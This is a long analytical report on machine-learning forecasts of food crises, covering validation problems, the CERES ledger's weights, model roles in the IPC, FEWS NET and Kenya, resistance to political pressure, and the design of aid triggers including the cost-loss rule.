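Researchers can compare forecasts with raw survey results, instead of the grade that analysts agreed on, to see whether a model predicts the hunger that households report. They should choose the indicators in advance, because indicators often disagree and it would otherwise be easy to pick the one that gives the best score.

Analysts can also notice that a survey is wrong. The University of Maryland's *AI Can Help Predict Food Crises, but Experts Advise Caution*, based on a *Nature Food* commentary led by Weston Anderson, describes a case from East Africa in 2022. Some households were in the most severe phase, but the representative survey data did not show it. Analysts recognised problems with the Household Hunger Scale and considered debt, livestock sales and livestock condition as well. Anderson says this let them recognise the severity early. A test based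 only on the survey would have marked an accurate warning as too severe. However, if evaluators may set aside a survey whenever experts distrust it, the test becomes circular again. They would need evidence that the experts did not use, such as a later count of deaths.

In a mortality study, interviewers usually ask a sample of households who has died over a certain period. Researchers can then compare the death rate with the famine threshold or with normal mortality. This is the most direct check on whether analysts or a model missed a disaster. If many people died of hunger and disease in a district that nobody had warned about, the miss is clear whatever phase the district was in. Interviewers may never meet families whose members all died or fled, so the true toll could be higher.

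A low death rate after a warning is weak evidence that the warning was wrong, because the aid that followed may have kept deaths down. In 2022, the IPC projected famine in parts of two districts in southern Somalia, Baidoa and Burhakaba. Aid increased, and no famine classification followed. Researchers at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine and Imperial College London later estimated about 43,000 excess deaths across the country that year. The estimate makes it hard to dismiss the warning as a false alarm about an ordinary drought, but because it covers the whole country, it cannot show whether those two districts would have passed the famine thresholds without the extra aid.

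To estimate what would have happened without aid, researchers need places where a warning did not bring aid. For example, if a model warned of a crisis in 100 districts and aid reached 60 of them, researchers could study the other 40.

| | Warned districts | Later in Phase 3+ |
|---|---|---|
| Aid arrived | 60 | 24 (40%) |
| No aid arrived | 40 | 28 (70%) |

Overall, 52% of the warnings came true. If the two groups were otherwise alike, 70% of the warnings would have come true without aid, so aid prevented about 18 crises.

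Districts that receive aid and districts that do not are rarely alike. Aid may not arrive because fighting has closed the roads, and the fighting also makes people hungrier. The 70% would then be too high an estimate for the other districts. Or an agency may send nothing because its staff know the harvest was good, in which case the 70% would be too low. Surveyors often cannot work in the districts that aid cannot reach.

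Comparing districts that received aid with districts that did not is more convincing when the reason some went without has little to do with local conditions. If an agency helps districts with a forecast probability of at least 50%, those at 49% and 51% should be nearly the same apart from the aid. Researchers can compare the two groups, but they need many districts near the threshold, and the result applies only to those districts. Recent aid cuts could provide another comparison where donors made them for reasons unrelated to local hunger.

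Validating a warning requires data on what happened after it was issued. *Whatever happened to the U.S. famine alert system that Trump shut down* (Bouscaren, August 2026) reported that FEWS NET had stopped posting data on Afghanistan, Somalia and Yemen, though FEWS NET said it would start again in September. The International Food Policy Research Institute's *When crises disappear from view* (2026) warns of a "growing humanitarian data drought".

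Researchers can at least prevent a model's own forecasts from changing the outcome by running it privately for a year and recording its forecasts without showing them to anyone who decides on aid. Other people's warnings will still bring aid, which can change the outcome. Withholding the forecasts is ethically difficult once there is good reason to think the model predicts crises that others miss.

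### CERES and its public ledger

In March 2026, CERES, Pedersen's system of weekly forecasts for 43 countries, began a public ledger, a list of forecasts that nobody can change afterwards. The system gives each forecast a timestamp and a cryptographic identifier, archives it, and is meant to grade it against IPC results after 90 days. The forecasts are free, and paid subscriptions to Pedersen's company, Northflow Technologies, support the work.

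The ledger addresses several weaknesses of tests on past data. Pedersen cannot use prices from the future, choose cut-offs after seeing the results or quietly drop a bad forecast. The ledger therefore has an advantage over nearly all the published evidence for other models.

It is also necessary, because there is very little other evidence that CERES works. Pedersen set the weights by hand, chose the four past emergencies used to check them, and describes those checks as in-sample, meaning they do not test the system on new cases. Another check used about 17 of 87 past IPC records. CERES ranked a randomly chosen positive case above a negative one 84% of the time, with a 95% interval from 63% to 100%. Pedersen calls this consistent with chance, which is too modest, since chance would be 50%, below the interval. But he had used the 87 records when he set the weights, so the 17 were not new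 cases, and he rightly says that the result should not count as evidence of skill.

The weights themselves raise doubts. CERES adds up weighted signals and converts the total, x, into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). One of its documented examples is a country in Phase 3, which counts as 0.50, with an overall stress score of 0.45 and no other signals. The published weights give these results:

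| Outcome within 90 days | Total | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 3+ | −2.10 + 5.80 × 0.45 + 2.40 × 0.50 = 1.71 | 85% |
| Phase 4+ | −3.80 + 4.50 × 0.45 + 3.20 × 0.50 = −0.175 | 46% |
| Famine | −6.00 + 4.00 × 0.45 + 4.50 × 0.50 = −1.95 | 12% |

A 12% chance of famine within three months is far too high for a country with moderate stress and no other warning signs. If ten of the 43 countries were in this position, the model would predict an average of more than one new famine among them every 90 days. The example also shows the circularity, because the last IPC phase directly raises the probability of Phase 3+ from 62% to 85%, and the ledger then uses the next IPC phase to decide whether the forecast was right.

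Pedersen expects a full analysis to take 12 to 24 months and require 2,500 to 5,000 pairs of forecasts and outcomes. Weekly forecasts for 43 countries produce 2,236 forecasts a year, but there will be far less independent evidence to score them against. IPC groups usually meet two to four times a year, which would provide at most 172 new national analyses. A dozen weekly forecasts may therefore all be scored right or wrong based on one workshop. The IPC also classifies areas within countries, while CERES forecasts whole countries, so the scores will depend on the rule for combining area classifications into one national result.

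The first outcomes were due between May and June 2026, and Pedersen planned to submit a paper on the early results in the second half of the year. By early December, all forecasts made by early September had reached the 90-day mark. It is not clear whether he has published any scores.

The scores, when available, will need a persistence baseline, since predicting Phase 3+ in Sudan every week would be right many times in a row. Pedersen also plans to re-estimate the weights from the outcomes, so he will have to score each version separately, using only forecasts made after he fixed its weights. Countries with no new IPC analysis should stay in the ledger as ungraded. If they are left out of the totals, the score will cover only the places where analysts could still work.

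## Where models enter the process, and whether they resist pressure

Pedersen publishes the CERES forecasts outside the IPC and FEWS NET. Other models supply figures to the people who assess food crises or send aid. These models can have four roles, which leave analysts with different amounts of control.

| Role | What the model supplies | Who decides the phase | In use by late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
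| Preparing data | Cleaned prices, crop estimates, text extracted from reports | Analysts | Yes |
| Estimating current conditions | A figure for places where nobody has done a survey | Analysts | Yes |
| Giving a second forecast | A probability or alert to compare with the analysts' own view | Analysts | Yes |
| Setting the classification | The phase itself | The model | No |

As of late 2026, no model sets an IPC or FEWS NET phase. In November, Machefer and colleagues, who include a member of the IPC's support unit, still described IPC phases as the result of consensus and FEWS NET's as based on expert scenarios. They write that their model "could underpin" a tool for aid agencies, but that the agencies would have to help design it.

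### Preparing data

FEWS NET has long used machine learning at this stage. *AI can boost, not replace, early warning systems that predict hunger crises* (Button, 2026) explains that FEWS NET's engineers use AI to clean and standardise data from many sources. They have begun to use language models to search thousands of old reports for links between the causes of hunger. *Machine learning "opens up new avenues" for crop yield forecasting* (Button, 2024) describes models that predict harvests in countries with few or inconsistent records.

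The World Bank's ZeroHungerAI project uses language models to turn local news reports into frequently updated indicators of food insecurity, according to *AI and Global Food Security*, Curtis, Swanson and Welsh's account of a December 2025 meeting on early warning.

A mistake in preparing data can still affect the phase classification. FEWS NET once tried to track livestock in East Africa with satellite images taken at noon, when cattle shelter under trees. The images showed no cattle. People who knew the region understood why, but a model using the images alone could have wrongly indicated that the herds had died.

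### Estimating current conditions

The World Food Programme (WFP) launched HungerMap Live, a public monitoring website, in January 2020. The first version used AI to estimate food insecurity in countries without enough data, according to *In Somalia, AI is helping deliver food to hungry families* (Steinberg, 2026). WFP released version 2.0 in April 2026 with more forecasting, so the platform now fills two of the four roles.

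It is not entirely clear how many countries the forecasts cover. WFP has advertised 60-day warnings for more than 90 countries, while Curtis and colleagues describe a 60-day pilot in four countries. In April, WFP announced forecasts for 16 hunger hotspots, made with predictive modelling that Google supported.

WFP staff in Somalia say the platform's AI tools helped them identify urgent need in Burhakaba, where they gave food to 48,000 people and nutrition support to 3,000 women and children. The AI's contribution is hard to judge because malnutrition figures for April had already shown that the district was in serious trouble. Steinberg notes that the platform cannot replace assessments on the ground.

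### Giving analysts a second forecast

The World Bank's 2024 alert model for Yemen uses six indicators: food prices, fuel prices, the exchange rate, drought, conflict and displacement. Penson and colleagues found that these gave the most accurate signals five months ahead. In September 2025, the leader of the World Bank team wrote for Food Tank that the team had deployed the model in Somalia and Yemen and was improving it with the IPC.

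The team leader put the model's accuracy at about 80%, based on how well it identified past crises rather than on live forecasts.

In Yemen, the alerts feed a bimonthly report by the World Bank, UN agencies and ACAPS, a humanitarian analysis group. The report does not replace the IPC's figures. Its eleventh issue, ACAPS's *Yemen Joint Monitoring Report* (2025), opens with the projection that 18.1 million people would be in Phase 3+ between September 2025 and February 2026.

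Kenya has gone further in making a model part of routine government work. ILRI's *Machine learning forecasts of child malnutrition integrated into Kenya’s drought early warning* (April 2026) announced that the National Drought Management Authority had formally adopted a model that forecasts child malnutrition one, three and six months ahead. The authority runs the model itself and updates it monthly. Government departments, UN agencies, donors and aid groups use the results when they meet to coordinate food security analysis. The model predicts malnutrition rates, and analysts determine the phase.

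The evidence for the model comes from *High-frequency monitoring enables machine learning–based forecasting of acute child malnutrition* (Constenla-Villoslada, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which used 3.6 million arm measurements that the authority's staff took from children between 2006 and 2020. The model had to predict which wards, the smallest areas in the study, would have more than 15% of young children acutely malnourished. The table compares the full model with a version without past malnutrition rates as an input.

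| | 1 month ahead | 3 months ahead | 6 months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, full model | 53% | 40% | 33% |
| Recall, without past malnutrition rates | 39% | 29% | 19% |
| Precision, full model | 51% | 32% | 18% |
| Precision, without past malnutrition rates | 41% | 32% | 19% |

These results are averages over 14 years, and they are much better than those of earlier attempts to predict child malnutrition. But when forecasting six months ahead, the full model missed two thirds of the cases, and more than four in five of its warnings were wrong. Such forecasts can be useful in a meeting where people have other evidence, but they would be a poor basis for an automatic decision.

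The International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI) has a model that predicts IPC phases directly. Food Security Portal's *Predicting Food Crisis* (2026) reports results, updated in July 2026, from testing the model on 52 countries for the year 2025. Three months ahead, the model caught 87% of Phase 3+ cases, and about 70% of its Phase 3+ predictions were correct.

The Portal emphasises the model's F2 score of 0.83–0.84. F2 is a version of F1 that gives more weight to recall. A rule that issued a warning in every case would also score 0.83 if half the cases were in Phase 3+, about the usual share in the IPC data used by Machefer and colleagues. The F2 score alone is therefore weak evidence that the model is useful.

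Yanyan Liu, the developer of IFPRI's model, sees it as a way to fill gaps, including in conflict zones. "We are not trying to replace IPC or FEWS NET," Liu says in CGIAR's *As famine data dries up, can AI step in?*

### Why demand for models has grown

FEWS NET went offline in January 2025, when the Trump administration froze foreign aid. Its contract had cost about $64 million the previous year, according to NPR's *A respected U.S. famine warning system is 'currently unavailable.' What's the impact?* The interruption lasted through June and disrupted two of that year's three main assessments.

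People soon began looking for substitutes. Columbia University says its researchers tried to "get something up and running to fill the gap". FEWS NET itself came under pressure to automate. Its principal data engineer, Dave English, said governments and agencies kept asking, "Why don't you just use AI for everything?" (Ferris, *Gaza and Sudan show why detecting famine cannot just be left to AI*). English said FEWS NET had talked to people developing AI tools to detect famine but had not yet seen anything "particularly useful". He was speaking in late 2025, before several of the systems described here were released or updated.

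Survey data were also becoming scarcer. The World Bank's *Global food security monitoring goes dark* reports that WFP's household interviews fell from 1.1 million in 2024 to 800,000 in 2025. By early 2026, the UN's refugee and migration agencies had cut their data staff by around 40%. In West and Central Africa, only two of 18 countries could support the March 2026 round of the Cadre Harmonisé with newly collected data.

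Missing surveys make a model both more attractive and less reliable. To estimate hunger in a district that has not been surveyed, a model must rely on relationships learned elsewhere or in the past. If those relationships no longer hold, there is no survey to reveal the error. The World Bank, which develops such models, warns that no amount of "algorithmic sophistication" can make up for not knowing whether conditions are changing.

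FEWS NET is running again, but with gaps in its coverage. Bouscaren reported that its regular August 2026 outlook on food aid needs left out Somalia, Afghanistan and Yemen. The United States had already cut aid to all three. FEWS NET had also published nothing on the hunger crisis in Gaza since the previous autumn. On 31 August, the State Department said that reporting on the three countries would resume in September, and that coverage had always varied with need, access, cost and "policy priorities".

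### The case for a larger role

The World Bank's team leader argues in Food Tank that models are faster and cheaper than field surveys, and that anyone who runs the same model gets the same result.

Speed is a strong argument for using models. A household survey may be out of date by the time analysts see it, and IPC groups meet only a few times a year. Kenya's model runs every month, and CERES runs every week.

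Repeatability would also fix an inconsistency in working groups, which have weighted the same indicators differently from one round to the next. *Inside the black box* also found that they did not treat closely correlated indicators as substitutes, so a district's phase could depend on which of two similar measures a survey included. A model would apply one rule throughout, but it would also repeat any error in that rule, including any tendency to undercount that it had learned from analysts' phases.

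The savings are smaller than they look, because most of these models depend on the work they might replace. IFPRI's model and the one built by Machefer and colleagues are trained on published phases, and Kenya's depends on staff measuring children every month. If a donor closed FEWS NET and kept a model trained on its phases, the model could still produce forecasts, but there would be no new FEWS NET phases to retrain it on or check its accuracy against.

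### The case for keeping models as analysts' tools

The main statement of the opposing view is *Responsible use of artificial intelligence and machine learning for food security*, a comment by Anderson, Becker-Reshef and colleagues published in *Nature Food* in August 2026. They argue that aid cuts are pushing early warning systems to use AI to save money, and that careless use could cause dangerous mistakes.

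Anderson and colleagues recommend using AI to improve monitoring and forecasts that rely on climate and satellite data, which are plentiful and regular. For data on prices, incomes and livelihoods, which are irregular and come from many sources, they would use AI to gather the information faster and make it easier to use, but leave the interpretation to analysts. An analyst would review every forecast before publication.

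One reason is that a model may not recognise a new kind of shock. English gives the example of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which suddenly threatened exports of wheat and fertiliser. A model trained on earlier years had no example of this in its data. An analyst could write down a new assumption about imports the same week.

Models also do not transfer easily between places. A model trained in the Horn of Africa, where many people herd animals and drought is a common cause of hunger, may be of little use in parts of Latin America where people depend on wages from coffee farms or mines.

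Parties to a conflict may also deliberately alter data, according to *Experts call for “human-in-the-loop” AI to safeguard global food security*, a summary by WorldPop, the research group of one of the co-authors. The University of Maryland warns that models can fail to recognise manipulated reports. An analyst who knows that a ministry exaggerates its harvests can discount the figures, or compare the area with a similar one where the data are better.

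Anderson, English and Hoffine all work for FEWS NET, so they have an interest in keeping analysts in charge. But Liu, Machefer and Michele Meroni, who build models that forecast phases, co-wrote the comment with them, which makes it harder to dismiss as FEWS NET staff defending their jobs.

These are good reasons not to let a model set phases, but weaker reasons to keep models from forecasting food insecurity at all. Analysts also struggle with new shocks, as FEWS NET did with COVID-19. The news-based model relied on the sort of mixed information that Anderson and colleagues would leave to people, yet it predicted far more past outbreaks than FEWS NET's analysts did. If analysts see such a forecast and remain free to reject it, they can benefit from it without depending on it.

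### Whether a model is harder to pressure than a committee

Supporters of a larger role for models could also make a political argument. Officials have expelled analysts from working groups, threatened them and fired them. Officials can't use jobs or travel permits as leverage over a formula, so they might have less to gain from pressure if a formula set the phase.

In a hypothetical case, a public model gives a district a 64% chance of being in Phase 3+. The agency that runs the model issues a warning at 60% or above, but a ministry wants to avoid the warning.

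| What the ministry does | Effect | What outsiders find if they rerun the model |
|---|---|---|
| Has the result changed to 55% before publication | No warning | 64%, which exposes the change |
| Reports food prices that are too low | The forecast falls to 55% | 55%, so nothing looks wrong |
| Blocks a survey that would have shown widespread hunger | The model runs without it and gives 57% | 57%, and a gap in the data |
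| Has the cut-off raised to 65% | No warning | 64%, and a new cut-off that someone has to justify |
| Has publication delayed by three months | The warning comes too late | 64%, if they can get the data themselves |

**A published rule exposes tampering with the calculation**, which is an advantage over a working group that debates in private. For this to work, the agency has to publish the code, the data and a record of every version. The public code and data from Machefer and colleagues meet part of this requirement, as does Pedersen's public ledger. Curtis and colleagues describe Kenya's tool as internal to the government. Outsiders who cannot rerun a model have to trust whoever operates it, much as they have to trust a committee.

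Governments have little control over data on rainfall and vegetation, which satellites measure, but they can often influence data on prices and harvests and the results of household surveys. English says governments can inflate crop yields in national statistics, and that official inflation figures can be very different from the price rises people experience. HLPE-FSN's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence, Digitalization and Data Governance for Food Security and Nutrition* (2026), a note by a UN panel of experts, says more generally that technical infrastructure "serves whoever controls the underlying data".

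In Kenya, one agency, the drought authority, collects the child measurements, runs the model and advises the government. In 2016, it changed where it measured children, and for about two years the figures were less consistent from month to month, which made the forecasts worse. There is no indication that the authority did this for political reasons, but a government that wanted to weaken the model could do the same and call it a routine survey change.

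Modellers could leave out the data that governments control, but the Kenyan model caught fewer cases without past malnutrition rates as an input. Even that version needed the authority's measurements for training. Modellers could also use news reports instead of official data, but a government can keep both journalists and surveyors out of a district.

Blocking data can also bias a forecast. Machefer and colleagues' model treats missing displacement figures as zero, so it could miss the displacement caused by a new war. A committee that knew about the war would not make that mistake, although someone might pressure it to ignore the war.

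Using a model still requires judgement. People choose what it predicts, which data it uses and how high the probability must be to trigger a warning. The World Bank had to decide how to weigh missed crises against false alarms, and Pedersen alone chose the initial weights for CERES. An official can put pressure on any of these decisions.

The timing of the decisions does offer some protection against pressure. A working group discusses each district by name, and everyone in the room knows whom a Phase 4 classification would embarrass. Modellers can fix a cut-off before they know which districts it will affect, so an official has less reason to fight over it. But an official who does get the cut-off changed affects every district at once, until someone reverses the change.

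A model trained on published phase classifications also learns from any that officials influenced. In South Sudan, working groups repeatedly reported many people in Phase 4 and nobody in Phase 5. If political pressure produced those figures, a model trained on them would keep underestimating the most severe hunger even after the officials responsible had left.

**A model's forecasts can still be suppressed**, because somebody has to pay for the system and decide what it publishes. In 2025, the US government's aid freeze took FEWS NET offline without anyone disputing a phase classification, and it could have shut down a model in the same way. Jeremy Konyndyk, a former senior USAID official, suspects that the missing country reports in August 2026 were an attempt to avoid documenting the harm from US aid cuts. The State Department's explanation, "policy priorities", could include that motive.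 If the code and data are public, other people can keep a model running after its funder withdraws, but only while someone continues to collect the data.

Using a model instead of a committee therefore makes only the calculation harder to influence, and only if outsiders can repeat it. Pressure on survey access or official statistics would affect both. Replacing the committee would also remove the people most likely to notice false data.

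A public second forecast would keep those people and make some kinds of pressure easier to see. An independent body could publish the model's result before the workshop, and the working group would explain any large difference. For example, the model might estimate that 28% of a district's people are in Phase 3+, while the group publishes 15%. The group may have a good reason, such as a food delivery missing from the model's data. If it cannot give one, donors and journalists can ask about the 13-point gap. A second forecast would not help if both estimates relied on the same false prices.

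## Forecast thresholds that release aid

An IPC threshold defines how severe conditions are, while a trigger is a rule for when to release money. The two are easily confused because the same figure can appear in both. If at least 20% of a district's people are in Phase 3 or worse, analysts map the district as Phase 3 or higher, but this doesn't oblige anyone to send money. When the projected share of Somalia's whole population in Phase 3 or worse passed 20% in 2020, however, it met the main condition for releasing UN funds. Whoever sets a trigger has to decide what counts as a crisis and how much a false alarm matters compared with a missed crisis.

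### Somalia, June 2020

OCHA's first trigger was for drought in Somalia, and the money came from the UN's Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF). OCHA's *Anticipatory Action Somalia* (2021) lists two conditions, both of which projections had to meet:

- More than 20% of the population will be in Phase 3+.
- Either the share in Phase 3+ will rise by a further 5%, or more than 2.5% of the population will be in Phase 4 or worse.

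The June 2020 version, *Anticipatory Action Plan for Drought in Somalia*, joined the three tests with "AND" and "OR" but left out "either", so a reader could conclude that 2.5% in Phase 4 was enough by itself, even with only 15% in Phase 3+. Neither version makes clear whether a 5% rise from 20% means 21% or 25%.

In June 2020, the projection for July to September put 22% of Somalis in Phase 3+, and CERF released $15 million. The causes of the hunger were locusts, floods and COVID-19. There was no drought, but the trigger did not include a test for rainfall. The plan did instruct the UN's humanitarian coordinator to check whether drought was the main cause, and warned that many of the planned activities would otherwise be of little use.

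*Learning from the Anticipatory Action Pilot in Somalia* (Gettliffe, 2021) draws on 24 interviews with people from OCHA and other agencies. OCHA's reasons for releasing the money included the principle that action should be the default once projections meet a trigger. CERF paid much faster than usual after receiving proposals, but agencies then had to adapt their drought activities to three other threats, each with its own timing. Gettliffe could not tell how far the work prevented harm rather than responding to it. The main constraint seems to have been the agencies' capacity to do the work, not money.

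The UN coordinator's statement in a CERF report is more positive. It says that the aid helped 638,718 people and attracted another $181 million, and that the combined funding helped keep 500,000 people from falling into Phase 3 or 4. The 500,000 figure depends on an estimate of what would have happened without the aid, which is very hard to make in a country facing three shocks at once.

### Ethiopia, December 2020

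OCHA's trigger for Ethiopia included a test for drought. CERF gives the conditions, and a region had to meet both.

| Condition | How a region could meet it |
|---|---|
| Food insecurity | At least 20% of people projected in Phase 4 or worse, **or** at least 30% projected in Phase 3+ and a rise of 5 percentage points from the current share |
| Drought | At least two seasonal forecasts giving a 50% or higher chance of below-average rain, **or** an IPC or FEWS NET report naming drought as a cause of the deterioration |

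The second food test is meant to identify places that are getting worse. A region going from 26% to 31% of its people in Phase 3+ would pass, while one going from 32% to 36% would fail, although a larger share of its people would be in crisis.

By late November 2020, four regions met the food condition. Rainfall forecasts conflicted, but food security reports named dry conditions as a cause. The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Predicting Drought-Related Food Insecurity in Ethiopia* (2021), an account by the OCHA team that designed the trigger, concludes that this evidence was enough to meet the trigger. CERF still split the $20 million, releasing $13.2 million in December for work that needed a long lead time and $6.8 million after the February forecasts confirmed that poor rains were likely.

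Splitting the payment was a sensible way to handle the uncertainty, but it required the kind of new decision that a trigger is meant to make unnecessary. *Evaluation Report of OCHA's Anticipatory Action Trigger* (2021) judged that the trigger had worked well, although nobody had planned for a two-stage release.

OCHA left out Tigray, which partly met the conditions, because war was the main cause of hunger there and the planned activities were for drought. Instead, OCHA sent Tigray $25 million from its emergency funds that December.

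CERF reports that the $20 million reached 903,275 people. *Anticipatory Action in Complex Crises* (Easton-Calabria, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023) analysed interviews with 405 people who had received some of this aid through FAO, and with 115 local leaders and other informants. Many recipients said that the aid should have come earlier, after the first poor rainy season, and that the single payment of $40 per household was too small for large families facing high food prices.

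Part of the delay comes from relying on food security projections. In the Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Lessons from Anticipatory Action in Ethiopia in 2021*, Willem Muhren of OCHA explains that assessments come out after the rainy season, too late to plant drought-resistant seeds. The centre has since focused on climate indicators for drought triggers in countries such as Niger and Chad.

### The Red Cross triggers

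The Red Cross usually combines a climate forecast with a measure of food insecurity. HeiGIT describes a two-stage trigger in Zimbabwe. The first stage uses forecasts of El Niño and La Niña, and the second releases money for food security work if FEWS NET projects Phase 4.

The trigger for Somalia works district by district. HeiGIT's *QGIS Trigger Workflow for Somalia* gives two conditions:

- The forecast of a 12-month rainfall index is below −1, which means unusually dry.
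- A food insecurity index, calculated from projected phases, is at least 0.7.

To calculate the food insecurity index, staff multiply the share of people living in areas mapped as Phase 3 by 1, the share in Phase 4 areas by 3 and the share in Phase 5 areas by 6, then add the results. Suppose 60% of a district's people live in Phase 3 areas and the rest in Phase 2 areas. The index is 0.6, which is too low for the Red Cross to act. If analysts move an area with 10% of the district's people from Phase 3 to Phase 4, the index rises to 0.5 + 3 × 0.1 = 0.8, and the Red Cross acts if the rainfall forecast is also low enough.

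Under these weights, one person in a Phase 4 area counts as much as three in a Phase 3 area. This ratio is a judgement about priorities, so data cannot show that it is correct.

HeiGIT and its Red Cross partners used FEWS NET's projections to choose the 0.7 cut-off, aiming to balance correct warnings against false alarms. In March 2025, with FEWS NET offline, they switched to the IPC's projections. The IPC projects Phase 4 less often in Somalia, so keeping the cut-off at 0.7 makes the trigger stricter, although nobody decided that fewer districts should receive aid.

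The Ethiopian Red Cross also stops early work if a second trigger is not met. The international Red Cross federation (IFRC 2023) describes a first trigger one month before the rainy season. The second comes one month after the season starts and requires a crop index to predict that yields will fall by more than half. In September 2024, the first trigger led to early work, but the second was not met because satellites showed little stress on vegetation and forecasters expected adequate rain. IFRC reports that the Ethiopian Red Cross stopped as planned, with much of its budget of about 500,000 Swiss francs unspent.

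### The cost-loss rule

Some agencies choose a cut-off by deciding how often they want to act. IRI, a climate institute at Columbia University, describes a World Food Programme plan for southern Ethiopia that should start actions for moderate drought in 35% of years. Choosing a frequency helps with budgeting but does not show whether acting is worth the money.

The cost-loss rule sets the forecast probability at which to release aid. If acting costs C, a crisis would cause a loss of L, and early aid would prevent the whole loss, then releasing aid lowers the expected cost when the probability of a crisis exceeds C/L.

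| | Crisis would occur | No crisis would occur |
|---|---|---|
| Act early | C | C |
| Do nothing | L | 0 |

If the probability of a crisis is p, doing nothing has an expected cost of p × L. Acting costs C either way. It is therefore worth acting when p × L is greater than C, or:

p > C/L

If acting costs $10 million and prevents a loss of $40 million, the cut-off probability is 10/40, or 25%. An agency that acts four times at exactly this probability will spend $40 million and, on average, prevent one loss of $40 million, so it breaks even with three false alarms in every four warnings. A high rate of false alarms therefore does not by itself show that a trigger is badly designed.

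Aid rarely prevents the whole loss. If it prevents only half, the $10 million saves $20 million, and the cut-off doubles to 10/20, or 50%. The difference can reverse a decision, as it does here when the probability of a crisis is 40%:

| | Expected cost of doing nothing | Expected cost of acting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid prevents the whole loss | 0.4 × 40 = $16 million | $10 million | Act |
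| Aid prevents half the loss | 0.4 × 40 = $16 million | 10 + 0.4 × 20 = $18 million | Do nothing |

If the aid prevented only a quarter of the loss, it would save at most $10 million, and sending it would not be worthwhile at any probability below 100%. So an agency whose aid is late or too small needs a more certain forecast to justify sending it, but waiting for that certainty usually delays the aid further.

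Some aid is useful even if the crisis never comes. A repaired borehole still supplies water in a wet year. If the $10 million brings $4 million of benefits when no crisis comes and still saves $40 million when one does, the cut-off falls from 25% to (10 − 4)/(40 − 4), or about 17%.

The rule needs a probability, which IPC projections do not provide. A projection that 18% of people will be in Phase 3+ does not show whether the chance of passing 20% is one in ten or nearly one in two. Model forecasts can provide that probability, which is an advantage if the probabilities are reliable. None of the triggers described here uses a machine-learning forecast of the phase.

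The Ethiopian Red Cross's first trigger requires a forecast with at least a 40% chance of below-normal rainfall for June to August, or 45% for the other two rainy seasons. Forecasters usually define "below normal" as the driest third of years, so 40% is only slightly above the ordinary chance of about 33%. Acting at 40% makes sense if early aid prevents losses of at least 2.5 times its cost when the season is dry.

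### Whose losses count

The formula looks objective, but L depends on whose losses the agency includes. In this invented example, acting always costs $10 million.

| Losses the agency counts | Loss prevented | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Only its own later spending on emergency aid | $12.5 million | 80% |
| Also families' lost crops, livestock and income | $40 million | 25% |
| Also deaths, valued at $60 million | $100 million | 10% |

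An agency using the first row would ignore most of the warnings it would act on under the other two, even with the same forecasts. The third row requires a value for human life, and basing that value on earnings would make poor people's deaths count for less. Even the second row can understate what poor families lose, because two cows may be a small loss to a trader but a herder's entire livelihood.

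C is also a matter of judgement, because when money is short, the real cost of acting is the good that the same $10 million would have done elsewhere. If it would certainly have prevented $20 million of losses in another country, the cut-off in the second row rises from 25% to 50%. Vanessa Roy of FEWS NET makes a similar point in *Are slow famine declarations costing lives?* (Edwards, 2023), where she says that the word "famine" attracts money to one area but also takes it from others.

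According to the evaluation of Ethiopia's trigger, setting thresholds "requires subjective decisions" and should involve the people affected. OCHA seems to have done little of this in its pilot. *Anticipatory Action Pilot in Ethiopia* (Gettliffe, 2021) reports that heads of international aid groups complained that OCHA had not adequately consulted communities or local organisations. One person involved in the pilot admitted, "we weren't good at engaging communities."

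### The CERES alert

CERES, the system of weekly forecasts with a public ledger, has three alert levels. Pedersen says that the highest puts catching crises ahead of avoiding false alarms, because a missed warning costs more than a false one. It applies if either of these is true:

- The probability of Phase 4 or worse within 90 days is at least 50%.
- At least three signals, such as drought and conflict, are unusually high at once.

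The 50% cut-off does not match Pedersen's reasoning. Let p be the forecast probability of a crisis, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. A warning is worthwhile when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which gives a cut-off of F/(F + M). In the earlier example, a false alarm wastes $10 million and a miss costs $30 million more than acting would have, so the cut-off is 10/40, or 25% again. A 50% cut-off treats the two errors as equally bad, so if a miss costs more than a false alarm, the cut-off must be below 50%.

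The second condition could in principle make up for this by catching countries with a probability below 50%. But the same signals also raise the probability. With three high signals, the published weights for Phase 4 or worse give −3.80 + 3.10 + 3 × 0.60 = 1.10, or 75%, before anything else is added. CERES also caps this figure at 70% of the probability of Phase 3+, which could lower it to 55%. Any country that meets the second condition has therefore already met the first. (One passage in Pedersen's paper leaves the number of signals out of this formula. The starting probability would then be 33%, and the second condition could add some alerts.)

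If Pedersen believes that a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off should be 25%. Lowering it now would still be premature, because nobody has shown that the probabilities are accurate. At 25%, even his example country with moderate stress and no other warning signs would get the highest alert.

CERES is not connected to any fund, so a false alarm mainly wastes the time of whoever looks into it. This favours a low cut-off, but people may stop paying attention if there are too many alerts. Luca Russo, FAO's lead analyst on food crises, has the same worry about famine declarations. He told Edwards that after a false one, "people will not listen next time".

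### Whether warnings bring money

A good threshold is of little use if donors do not respond to warnings. The Feinstein International Center's *Do Famine Declarations Really Lead to Increased Funding?*, by Maxwell and Hailey with Matthew Day, compares funding before and after 16 findings about famine or Phase 5 between 2011 and 2022. The table gives some of its country-level results.

| Country and date | Finding | Funding in the four months before | Funding in the four months after |
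|---|---|---|---|
| Somalia, July 2011 | Famine | $94 million | $1,028 million |
| South Sudan, February 2017 | Famine | $343 million | $495 million |
| South Sudan, December 2020 | Famine likely | $249 million | $197 million |
| Somalia, January 2017 | Projected famine | $202 million | $570 million |
| Ethiopia, July 2021 | Risk of famine | $737 million | $588 million |
| Somalia, April 2022 | Risk of famine | $366 million | $1,107 million |
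| Somalia, August 2022 | Projected famine | $1,107 million | $431 million |

Funding rose in only seven of the 16 cases, and no later increase was nearly as large as Somalia's in 2011. Increases could also be temporary, as in South Sudan, where annual funding stayed at about $1.2 billion from 2016 to 2018.

Maxwell, Day and Hailey say that warnings appear to have more effect than declarations, but their figures support this only weakly. Funding rose after three of the four findings of famine or likely famine, but after only three of the eight risk statements and projections, and two of those three were in Somalia.

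The comparison also cannot separate the effect of a finding from everything else that influenced funding. Donors say they settle most of their budgets long before the money arrives. In Somalia, funding fell after the August 2022 projection largely because the United States had already paid for a big increase that spring. That increase followed internal messages from FEWS NET going back to late 2021. Counting only the four months around a public statement can therefore miss the effect of an earlier warning.

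### Somalia in 2011

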